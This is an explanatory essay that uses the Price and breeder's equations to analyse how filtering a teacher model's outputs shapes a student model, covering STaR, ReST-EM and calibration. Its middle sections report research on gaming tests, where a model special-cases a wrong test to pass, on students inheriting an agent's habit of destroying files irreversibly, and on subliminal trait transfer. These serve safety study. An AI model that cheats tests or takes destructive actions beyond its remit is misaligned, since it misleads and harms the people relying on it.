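Okasha and Otsuka also give a three-part form of the equation, which helps to explain why the −0.051 is hard to assign:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + Cov(w, Δz)/w̄ + E(Δz)

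Making all parents equally fit removes Cov(w, z)/w̄ and Cov(w, Δz)/w̄, so their sum is the difference that selection makes. Making all copies perfect removes Cov(w, Δz)/w̄ and E(Δz), so their sum is the difference that transmission bias makes. Cov(w, Δz)/w̄ is part of both differences.

To use this form, we need a Δz for each of the teacher's answers. One way to read the 0.7 rule is that each kept answer has its own descendants, a set of student answers of which 70% copy its caution score and 30% follow the base model's habits. The descendants of a cautious answer are then cautious 82% of the time (Δz = −0.18), and those of any other answer are cautious 12% of the time (Δz = +0.12). The average Δz over all the teacher's answers is 0.40 × (−0.18) + 0.60 × 0.12 = 0. Over the kept answers it is −0.051, because a larger share of them are cautious.

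The three parts are therefore +0.171, −0.051 and 0. Selection makes a difference of +0.12, which matches the control, and transmission bias makes a difference of −0.051. These two differences don't add up to the observed change because both include the same −0.051, which exists only when filtering and imperfect copying occur together.

This calculation gave a Δz to 6,500 discarded answers that have no descendants. Price's convention was to set Δz to zero in such cases. Another option is to use the average Δz of the parents that do have descendants. For causal analysis, Okasha and Otsuka prefer the Δz that each parent would have had if it had left descendants.

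| Δz entered for discarded answers | E(Δz) over all 10,000 answers | Difference made by the filter | Implied score of the random-subset student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.018 | +0.138 | 0.382 |
| Average of the kept answers | −0.051 | +0.171 | 0.349 |
| Value if the filter had kept them | 0 | +0.12 | 0.40 |

The choice doesn't affect the ordinary Price equation, which multiplies each discarded answer's Δz by a fitness of zero, but it does change the implied result of the control. Okasha and Otsuka point out that nobody can observe what a childless individual's offspring would have been like. A developer can come close to observing the equivalent for discarded answers, because the random subset includes many of them.

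Some biologists combine the two covariances into one. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version of the equation in which fitness covaries with the offspring's trait, z′, instead of the parent's:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(z′ − z)

In the example, this gives +0.12 and 0. The change from the teacher to the random-subset student directly estimates E(z′ − z), and the remaining change from that student to the filtered student estimates the covariance.

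### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of selection with a simpler formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The response is the change in the average from one generation to the next. In this formula, heritability is the share of a difference between parents that reappears between their offspring. Under the 0.7 rule, a cautious answer and an incautious one differ by 1, and their descendants differ on average by 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70. Heritability is therefore 0.7, and the response is 0.7 × 0.171 = +0.12.

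Okasha and Otsuka derive the breeder's equation from their causal model, assuming that the average Δz is zero and that no hidden cause links fitness to the offspring's trait. They stress that heritability and the selection differential are multiplied, so neither has its own share of the response. The +0.12 therefore cannot be divided between the filter and the accuracy of training, because either one alone would have produced no change.

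The developer can still change the filter and the training separately and predict the result. If the filter kept only cautious answers, the mean score of the kept answers would be 1, the selection differential would be 0.60 and the response 0.42, and the student would score 0.82. With the original filter, if better training raised heritability to 0.9, the student would score 0.554.

These are forecasts about students that nobody has trained yet. The Price equation can't provide them, and Soubki and colleagues offer their version as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. The breeder's equation can make forecasts, but it can be wrong. Okasha and Otsuka note that it almost never holds exactly for data from a real population, although breeders have long found it useful.

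A developer can check the 0.7 with a weaker filter. A filter that keeps half of the cautious answers and 40% of the others has a kept mean of 0.455, and the predicted student score is 0.438. If the student scored 0.50 instead, and chance could not explain the difference, training would not pass on a constant share of the selection differential, so the developer would have no good reason to trust the prediction of 0.82 for a filter much stricter than any already tested.

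### Records a developer needs

Each accounting requires different data, and some of it is easy to lose.

| Calculation | What to record |
|---|---|
| Output-level accounting | Every answer the teacher wrote, its trait score and the filter's decision; the student's test score |
| Realised-change accounting | The weights of both models; answers sampled from the teacher; the probability of each answer under both models; the sampling settings |
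| Model-level accounting | The test scores of all teachers and students; how many answers each teacher wrote, and which of them entered the training set |
| Random-subset control | The answers in the random subset; the training settings; the test scores of both groups of students |

Developers have little reason to store rejected answers after training. Without those answers, they can still calculate the mean of the kept answers, but they can't calculate the selection differential or draw a random subset of all the answers. Where people do the filtering, several reviewers should judge some of the same answers, because no one can estimate a keep probability between 0 and 1 from a single verdict.

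Realised-change accounting requires probabilities that match how the teacher actually produced its answers. Soubki and colleagues stored the exact tokens, including the end-of-answer marker, and sampled directly from the model's own probabilities. Many systems never sample the least likely tokens. If the teacher used such a cut-off and the student did not, the student could write answers the teacher never would, and average fitness would fall below 1. Soubki and colleagues also saved the model after every update, 101 versions per run in the sycophancy experiment. For an internal trait, a developer also has to score the same text with both models.

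A developer who buys answers from another company's model may not be able to get the probabilities. That would rule out realised-change accounting, but the other two accountings and the control need only the teacher's answers and a way to score them.

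## Traits that pass through a filter or grow in spite of it

Output-level accounting requires a trait score for each of the teacher's answers. Scoring is easy in the running example because a cautious answer contains a warning that both the filter and the developer can find. But a student can acquire a trait from text that shows no sign of it, and a trait can become more common even after a filter has removed every instance.

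### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up its teacher's preferences from unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. As Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a system prompt told the teacher that it loved owls, and the teacher then wrote sequences of numbers. After a filter removed any reference to the trait, a student trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

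The filter for the number sequences checked their format and removed 23% to 38% of them, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. Cloud and colleagues then drew 10,000 of the remaining sequences for each student, so that all students had the same amount of data. In other experiments, they had the teacher write code or work through mathematics problems. Teachers they had trained to misbehave in a broad range of situations also passed on their misbehaviour through numbers, even after a further filter had removed numbers with negative associations.

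Transmission required the teacher and student to have the same or closely matched base models, and most attempts with unrelated models failed. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), a single small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The theorem assumes that both models started from the same weights. The teacher is then the base model plus some change, and a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers takes on part of that change, including the liking for owls. A student with different starting weights could learn to write the same numbers through an unrelated change.

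The theorem covers one small step, whereas real training takes many. It doesn't predict how strongly a particular trait will show afterwards. Cloud and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they studied simplistic, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper.

### Scoring the trait on the same prompts

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* gives the figures needed for a full account. The students trained only on digits and punctuation. Each model then answered the same 20 questions about choosing an animal. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6%, and the untrained base model in none of its 300.

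Suppose we score the training text for mentions of owls. The kept mean is 0 and the student scores 0.556, so the training shift is +0.556, and the student seems to have gained a trait in training that its parents lacked. If we compare the same student with the teacher instead, the score falls from 1.00 to 0.556, so the transmission term is negative (−0.444) and the student has inherited the trait imperfectly.

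The positive figure is a mistake, because it subtracts the teacher's score on number prompts from the student's score on animal questions. Changing the prompts changes the trait being measured, so teacher and student need to be scored on the same prompts.

The running example shows how much the possible comparisons differ. Suppose the teacher, which is cautious 40% of the time, is a fine-tuned version of a base model that is cautious 20% of the time. The teacher answers 10,000 arithmetic questions without any warnings, and a filter keeps 3,500 of the answers. A fresh copy of the base model trains on those 3,500 and then gives cautious answers to 30% of the usual test prompts.

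| Comparison | Score before | Student's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept arithmetic answers and student | 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Teacher and student | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Base model and student | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

The Price equation divides the change in the teacher-student row. The last row is also a valid comparison and gives the change in the student itself. Only the +0.30 mixes two kinds of prompt. This mistake is easy to miss in the owl experiment, because the base model never mentioned owls and comparing it with the student also gives +0.556.

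The filter's selection term for caution on arithmetic prompts is exactly zero because every arithmetic answer scores 0, and a constant has zero covariance with anything. Output-level accounting can't extend to caution on the test prompts because the filter never processed any answers to them. Model-level accounting puts the −0.10 in the transmission term, which is reasonable here. Realised-change accounting, applied to the test prompts, would record the same −0.10 as selection, even though nobody selected any of those answers.

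Some teachers mention the trait even when answering unrelated prompts. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, two teachers trained with larger sets of adjustable weights mentioned owls in 72% to 83% of their number completions. The filter kept only 15% and 6% of their completions, so the selection term for owl mentions on number prompts was strongly negative. Their students named owls in 1.7% and 0% of answers to the animal questions. The filter may have removed the trait, but the small training sets could also explain the result. A filter that can't detect a trait may still limit it by leaving the student little to learn from.

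Whether a student shows a trait can also depend on the system prompt. The students trained with the model's default system prompt in place. When the experimenters removed it, the teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers, but students at the end of a chain of ten mentioned none, and first-generation students showed the same pattern. The students' measured internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction. A developer who tested only without the system prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

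The choice of which trait to measure can also mislead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often shifted toward colours related to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more than toward the favourite itself. Measuring only the shift toward the teacher's favourite could therefore miss most of the change.

### Reviewers who read for meaning

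A filter for digits and punctuation is crude, and a careful reader might screen ordinary prose more effectively. Gisler and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. The teacher, prompted to love a certain animal, paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects. A language-model judge discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A second judge later rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases.

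Preference for the animal was 19.1 percentage points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles than among students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt. The increases for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the one for owls was not statistically significant. When the teachers paraphrased insults to their favourite animal, the students' preference for it still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A prediction based on the opinion of dolphins expressed in these paraphrases would get both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

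In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks. Their filter discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "remove" and "wipe". It kept 64, 245 and 127 plans in three runs, compared with at least 397 from control teachers.

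The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The three runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, and a control showed that some of the effect came from this style of training in general. That general effect disappeared when agents could investigate before acting, but the students still irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

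A language-model auditor did not prevent the transfer either. Dang and colleagues note that a filter can itself leave a pattern across the training set, which an auditor judging one example at a time may miss. A human reviewer reading the plans one by one would have the same difficulty.

These experiments show that a training set can be unsafe even if every item in it was approved. Review still removes the open instances of a trait, which would presumably transmit it more strongly. Gisler and colleagues also suggest tracking which model wrote the text and testing that model directly, neither of which depends on reading the text. In all of the experiments above, a direct test of the teacher would have revealed the trait, provided the developer knew what to test for.

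Researchers still disagree about how widely the problem occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In those experiments, the effect disappeared when training could change all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect reliably only with LoRA, but they regard this as part of the mechanism, not an artefact. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't determine whether the effect depends on LoRA in the GPT models. There is also some evidence against the shared-base condition. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that ordinary language can carry a trait between different kinds of model, and they suggest that numbers just carried traits poorly between such models.

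### Filters that use more than the text

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced a teacher model's number sequences with synthetic ones that kept only part of the original data. For four combinations of trait and model, the synthetic sequences preserved between 40% and 92% of the trait transfer. A good part of the signal that transmits a trait may therefore lie in fairly simple statistics, such as which number the teacher tends to write first.

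A better trait score for a number sequence would therefore be its influence on the student's answers about animals. Sequences differ in that influence even when none mentions an animal, and a filter could covary with it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to build such filters in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*. One type uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each token pushes the student toward the trait. Another looks for divergence tokens, where teachers with different favourite animals would have continued differently.

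The filters worked well when Qwen2.5-3B learned a preference for dogs. The tenth of tokens with the highest estimated influence had the same effect as the whole dataset, and removing the most influential sequences brought the preference below that of the untrained model. The same method was much less effective for elephants, and filtering whole sequences made almost no difference in OLMo-3-7B. Filtering single tokens generally worked better than filtering whole sequences, and divergence tokens were usually the best guide to what to filter.

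Both methods require the developer to suspect a particular trait. Gradient estimates need examples of the behaviour, and divergence tokens need extra teachers with other preferences. Egan and colleagues avoid this requirement by working on the student's weights. One teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and a separate copy of the same base model is trained on each. The teacher's trait should change the weights similarly each time, while the skills for each task should change them by varying amounts. Dividing the average change in each direction by its variance therefore picks out the trait.

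Subtracting that direction suppressed the animal preferences with almost no loss of task performance. But the method always returns some direction, so a person has to exaggerate it and check whether the model's behaviour shows a trait or only a skill. The method discards no text and reduces what the student inherits after filtering, so in model-level accounting its effect belongs to the transmission term.

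### More cheating from honest answers

In subliminal learning, the filter cannot detect the trait in the data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) studied a trait that their filter could identify almost perfectly. They asked GPT-4o-mini to write short programs and gave it test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by cheating, which meant writing a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt encouraged it to do so and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, it cheated 28% of the time.

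The experimenters sampled ten answers to each problem and used a language-model judge to pick out the honest ones. One of them then checked the results by hand and removed two or three cheats the judge had missed. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 answers with the system prompt removed. (STaR, covered in the next section, also removes a hint before training.) On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original model. A control model trained with the system prompt left in place cheated less than the original.

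Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning that came before each honest program. This reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the kept answers, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. The filter checked only the final program, so the reasoning entered the training set like a hitchhiking trait. With the system prompt removed, the student learned to reason about passing the tests without being told to.

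The filter lowered the cheating rate from 0.28 to 0, which is a selection differential of −0.28 in the Price equation. Because the filtered rate is 0, the training shift equals the student's cheating rate and is positive if the student ever cheats. Selection and transmission have opposite signs, as in Nettle's simulation of prestigious but difficult music, but this proves very little here because the control student's training shift was also positive.

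In the running example, suppose a special prompt raises the teacher's caution from 0.40 to 0.70. The developer discards every cautious answer and trains two students on the remaining answers, one with the prompt removed and one with it left in. The developer then tests both students without the prompt.

| Step | Prompt removed for training | Prompt left in for training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher without the special prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
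| Effect of the prompt on the teacher | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Selection differential | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Training shift | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| Student without the special prompt | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Caution rises by 0.05 in one student and falls by 0.15 in the other, even though the signs in the two columns are identical. Removing the prompt accounts for the 0.20 difference between the students. The rule about using the same prompts also applies here, so the fair starting point for a student tested without the special prompt is 0.40. A developer who started from the teacher's 0.70 instead would report that caution had fallen in both students.

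Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, to see whether the effect was a form of subliminal learning. When they removed the system prompt, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in, so the effect does not depend entirely on a shared base model. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where subliminal learning may have added to it.

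Training on cheating answers with the prompt removed produced the most cheating, which suggests that the filter did help. Azarbal and colleagues report that training on honest answers without the prompt led to nearly as much cheating as training on cheating answers with it. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because, as a reader of the post pointed out, students trained with the prompt may have learned to cheat only when told to. Another reader suggested that the filter had changed the mix of problems by removing those where cheating is common. Sampling ten answers to each problem makes this less likely, because even those problems will often yield an honest answer.

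The experiment shows that correct verdicts on final answers don't guarantee an honest student. Nobody had yet tried a filter on the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that one would fail. One of the experimenters predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The experimenters also hadn't trained a student on the programs alone, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible. The result covers one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and Azarbal and colleagues think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

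The control student's result suggests a remedy, inoculation prompting, which Egan and colleagues list among the defences against subliminal learning. It adds the prompt that produced the trait to the training examples, much as the control student's training did. The developer has to know the prompt, which is easy for the company that wrote it but may be impossible for a buyer of the text.

### Good answers in the wrong setting

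A filter can fail even without a biased teacher or a misleading prompt. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on answers that were appropriate in context, such as advice to choose farm animals by sex for breeding. A language-model judge had removed the few answers it considered misaligned, generally fewer than 1%. The share of misaligned answers to questions about the equal treatment of men and women rose from 0.6% to 3.4% before training to between 29.2% and 51.1% afterwards.

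Bakman and colleagues scored the models on the same questions before and after, so the difference is a real change in the models, not an accounting error. The filter judged the advice correctly for the farmyard, but the student models applied it to people. A reviewer would have had to predict that from the training text alone. In a similar experiment on privacy, mixing in general safety data did not reliably help, even with four times as many safety examples as training examples. Adding good answers from the affected subject did help, but the developer first has to identify that subject, and broad safety tests showed little change.

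## STaR: filtered answers, hinted answers and retraining from the base model

In the honest-programs experiment, the developers deleted a prompt before training on the answers it had produced. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, similarly removes hints before training. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a loop in which a language model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. When the model fails, the loop gives it the right answer as a hint and has it try again. The filter, the hinted answers and the retraining from the base model each have a different place in the Price equation.

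### The algorithm

The training set consists of questions with known answers but no worked reasoning. One round goes as follows.

1. Take the current model as the teacher. In the first round, this is a copy of the original model.
2. Give the teacher every question, preceded by a few worked examples, and have it write its reasoning and a final answer. The teacher always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so it produces one answer per question.
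3. Ask every question again with the right answer marked as a hint, so that the teacher can reason backwards from it.
4. Keep each unhinted answer that ends in the right result.
5. Where the unhinted answer was wrong, keep the hinted answer if it ends in the right result, and delete the hint from the question.
6. Train a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept in steps 4 and 5. This student is the next teacher.

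The rounds continue until accuracy levels off. Nothing in the loop checks the reasoning itself. Zelikman and colleagues assume that reasoning is better when it leads to a right answer. They name expert iteration, a search-based method covered in the next section, as an inspiration.

### Results in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their tests included CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

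| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Share of its questions used | GSM8K accuracy | Share of its questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 36.6% | about 0 | 3.1% | about 0 |
| Final answers only | 60.0% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 69.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 86.7% | 10.7% | 28.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after training on final answers. When adding two numbers, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning. These scores are low by today's standards, but the comparisons still indicate what each part of the loop added.

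Hints raised accuracy by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 on GSM8K, where they supplied 0.5% of the training questions. They also let the model learn to add numbers of several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. Without hints, the model had few right answers to longer sums to learn from, so it did badly on each length until it had learned the next shorter one.

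### Selection among questions

A filter can make a trait more common by keeping more of the answers that have it to any given question. It can also do so by keeping more answers to the questions where the trait is common anyway. The nested Price equation separates these effects if we use questions as the groups. Let Zᵢ be the average trait score of the answers to question i, and Aᵢ the share of them that the filter keeps. If every question gets the same number of answers, then

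kept mean − z̄ = Cov(A, Z)/Ā + E[Covᵢ(a, z)]/Ā

The first term measures selection between questions, and the second measures selection between answers to the same question. STaR has only one answer per question, so the covariance within each question is zero and its filter selects only between questions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 60 easy and 40 hard questions. The trait is a self-check, in which the teacher reviews its work before giving a final answer. The teacher self-checks more often on hard questions, but on questions of equal difficulty, self-checks don't affect whether its answer is right.

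| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| With a self-check | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Right answers | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Right answers with a self-check | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Share with a self-check before filtering | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Share with a self-check after filtering | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.333 |

The share falls by 0.047, entirely through selection. E(az) is 0.20 and āz̄ is 0.60 × 0.38 = 0.228, so the covariance is −0.028, and dividing by 0.60 gives −0.047. Self-checks became rarer because the filter removed three quarters of the hard questions and only a sixth of the easy ones, not because it penalizes self-checks themselves.

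As with the medical prompts earlier, a perfect student tested on the original mix of questions would reverse part of the change calculated here. It would score 0.38, and its training shift of +0.047 would cancel the selection term. So selection among questions need not change how a model answers any particular question.

For the trait of being right, the filter raises the share in the example from 0.60 to 1 by dropping the 40 failed questions. The student becomes more accurate only if it applies what worked on the solved questions to others. A small test suggests that this happened with GPT-J. Zelikman and colleagues took questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the reasoning. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR reasoning above the earlier reasoning. The filter would have accepted either answer, so it can't have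 selected the better one directly. Either good reasoning carried over from other questions, or training improved it in some other way.

The grouping matters, as it did for Jäger's coloured shapes. If we put all two-digit sums in one group, the filter does choose among the answers in that group, and part of the selection between questions becomes selection within groups. This grouping is more useful when the student treats all two-digit sums alike.

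The filter also passes some bad reasoning. On a five-option question, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as matching related words raise this to about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the kept answers merely restated the question as if that were an argument. They expect STaR to struggle on yes-or-no questions, where half of all guesses are right.

### Hinted answers

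Now suppose that hints let the teacher reach the right result on all 40 remaining questions. Because the hint gives the teacher the result in advance, only 10% of its hinted answers include a self-check. The training set now has 100 answers, of which 20 + 4 = 24 include a self-check. The share has fallen from 0.38 to 0.24.

The Price equation compares each original unit with its own descendants, as Mann stresses. If the unit is a question, each question starts and ends with one answer, so all questions have equal fitness and the covariance is zero. Nothing changed for the 60 solved questions. For the other 40, the share with a self-check fell from 18/40 = 0.45 to 0.10. The transmission term is 0.40 × (−0.35) = −0.14, which is the entire change.

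The filter rejected the same 40 answers as before. These rejections counted as selection without hints, but with hints the loop replaces each rejected answer instead of discarding it, so the selection term drops to zero.

In practice, hints don't always lead to a correct answer. In the last CommonsenseQA round, the model answered 78.2% of the training questions correctly without hints, and hints added another 8.5%, or about two fifths of the failures. Suppose hints lead to correct answers on 20 of the 40 failed questions in the example, and 9 of the 20 original answers to those questions had a self-check. The training set then has 80 answers, and 22 of them (a share of 0.275) have a self-check. Selection accounts for 29/80 − 0.38 = −0.0175 of the change and transmission for 20 × (−0.35)/80 = −0.0875. On GSM8K, more than 70% of the questions never reached the final training set, so selection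 among questions could have a much larger effect.

STaR deletes the hint before training, so the student sees the plain question followed by reasoning that the teacher could write only because it knew the answer. The student learns to reason as if it had worked the answer out. That is the purpose of the method, but it could also teach the student to settle on an answer early and argue towards it.

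### Two ancestors

Each round ends by retraining from the original model, so from the second round on, each student has two ancestors. Its starting weights come from the original model, and its training data come from the previous student.

Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the base model to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns its training questions too closely and does worse on others. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, later compared restarting with continuing to train the same model, using ReST-EM, a relative of STaR. Both gave similar results on the kind of programming task used for training, but the restarted model did substantially better on a different programming test.

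When a descendant has more than one ancestor, Frank assigns a fraction of it to each. In the earlier case, the teacher is cautious 40% of the time, the original model 20%, and the student 46%. The training rule counts the kept answers at 0.7 and the starting weights at 0.3, so we can use these numbers as the fitness of the two ancestors.

- The two ancestors have a mean score of 0.30, so the total change is +0.16.
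- Selection contributes (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20) − 0.30 = +0.04, because the more cautious ancestor has more influence.
- Transmission contributes 0.46 − 0.34 = +0.12.

If we had counted the teacher as the only parent, the change would have been +0.06, all of it transmission. Counting both ancestors gives a transmission term that matches the filter's effect, which we estimated at +0.12 in this case using the random-subset control. The two match only because we knew the fractions. A developer would have to estimate them for a real student, for example by changing the training data and measuring how far the student moves.

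The human-written worked examples in the prompt are a further influence. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that when these examples stayed in the teacher's prompt in later rounds, its reasoning stayed much closer to their style. Including the examples during training also raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, from 69.9% to 72.5% with hints and from 60.9% to 68.8% without hints.

### Missing ancestors

Some training data, such as human-written answers added by a developer, have no ancestor among the teacher's answers. The ordinary Price equation cannot account for them because it traces every descendant to a member of the earlier population. Biologists have the same difficulty with migrants. According to *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, ecologists who count a population can add terms for arrivals and departures, but migration is harder to fit into an equation built on links between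 ancestors and descendants.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, solved this by allowing any pattern of links. An ancestor can have any number of descendants, and a descendant can have any number of ancestors, including none. Let c be the number of links leading from an ancestor, divided by the average over all ancestors, and let d be the number of links leading to a descendant, divided by the average over all descendants. Then

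Δz̄ = Cov(c, z) + average change per link − Cov(d, z′)

The first two terms correspond to selection and transmission. The third compares descendants that have many links with those that have few. When every descendant has the same number of ancestors, d doesn't vary, so the third term is zero and the equation reduces to the Price equation. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, calls descendants without recorded parents "orphans" and extends the equation to continuous populations. LaGatta also allows for descendants with one recorded parent and one unrecorded. A STaR student fits this case if we record only where its data came from.

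Suppose the developer in the running example adds 500 human-written answers, 20% of them cautious, to the 3,500 that passed the filter. The training set then has 2,100 cautious answers out of 4,000, a share of 0.525, which is 0.125 above the teacher's 0.40. The first term is still +0.171, and the second is zero because the filter changed no answers. The third term subtracts the covariance of d with caution. Each kept answer has d = 4,000/3,500 = 1.143 and each human-written answer has d = 0, so the covariance is 0.571 − 0.525 = +0.046. The total change is 0.171 − 0.046 = +0.125.

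Frank gives a simpler version. If a fraction p of the descendants have no ancestors,

Δz̄ = (1 − p) × (selection + transmission) + p × (mean of the unlinked descendants − z̄)

Human answers make up one eighth of the training set, so the filter's part is 0.875 × 0.171 = +0.15 and the human part is 0.125 × (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.025. The total is the same, but the filter's part falls from +0.171 to +0.15 because Frank's version counts the dilution by human data there. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's version puts the entire effect of mixing in human data, including this dilution, in the third term. Developers who report a figure for the filter after adding human data should say which version they used.

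The same equation can also be applied to a population of answers instead of questions. The 40 hinted answers are then orphans, because the teacher wrote them without seeing or editing its failed answers. Frank's version gives 0.60 × (−0.047) = −0.028 for selection and 0.40 × (0.10 − 0.38) = −0.112 for the orphans, which again add up to −0.14. Counting questions seems more natural for STaR, since the loop produces each hinted answer to replace a failed one. The orphan term better describes human answers to unrelated questions, which don't replace failed answers.

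Data from outside the loop can also bring back what the loop has lost, which a filter cannot do. Le compares fresh text to migrants that reintroduce rare words, and describes an original corpus that stays in the training mix as a permanent source of migrants. This benefit may not show in a trait's average. If the 500 human answers had been cautious 40% of the time, the orphan part in Frank's version would have been zero, even if those answers contained kinds of warning that the teacher no longer wrote.

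### Many answers per question

ReST-EM again has selection within questions. Singh and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 models write 32 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 programs for each problem in APPS, a set of coding exercises. They sampled the answers instead of always taking the most probable token, so one problem could have both right and wrong answers. They kept at most 10 right answers per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. The method uses no hints and retrains from the base model each round.

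The EM in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In the first step, ReST-EM weights each output's probability by its reward. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this gives the distribution of kept outputs for each question, k(y), from output-level accounting. The second step fits the student to that distribution. The two steps match the selection differential and the training shift, apart from the effect of the cap.

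To see what the cap does, suppose that the teacher writes 20 answers to each of the 100 questions in the self-check example and that self-checks now help.

| | Each easy question | Each hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a self-check | 6, of which 6 are right | 10, of which 4 are right |
| Answers without one | 14, of which 10 are right | 10, of which 1 is right |

As before, 38% of all the answers include a self-check. The filter's effect depends on how many right answers per question the developer keeps.

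| Most answers kept per question | Answers kept | Share with a self-check | Selection between questions | Selection within questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,160 | 0.448 | −0.046 | +0.114 | +0.068 |
| 10 | 800 | 0.481 | −0.030 | +0.131 | +0.101 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.545 | 0 | +0.165 | +0.165 |

The filter favours self-checks within questions because they lead to right answers, but it works against them between questions because easy questions have more right answers. A cap on answers per question works like the quota on teachers in the earlier example. With a cap of 5, every question supplies the same number of answers, so there is no selection between questions. With only one greedy answer per question, the filter could not have selected for self-checks within questions.

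In an experiment that was almost the reverse of STaR, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems with at least one right answer among the samples and kept one right answer to each, chosen at random. Among those problems, all selection was within questions. A model trained on these answers did better than one trained on human-written solutions to the same problems, which suggests that adding human data doesn't always help. Partly for this reason, ReST-EM leaves out human data, which the earlier method ReST mixed in.

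The two groups disagree about how to get answers to hard questions. Instead of hints, Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at higher temperatures, which makes a model's choices more random. The resulting models were worse than those trained without hints, because sampling this way produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. Singh and colleagues found in early experiments that hints also led to many more right answers with wrong reasoning. Each result may be correct for the model tested. GPT-J could barely add two-digit numbers at first, so lucky guesses made up a larger share of its right answers than they would for PaLM 2.

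### The cost to calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that STaR damages calibration because the student never trains on wrong answers and so doesn't learn what they look like. They asked each model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "yes", relative to "no", as its confidence. They then grouped the answers by confidence and calculated the calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

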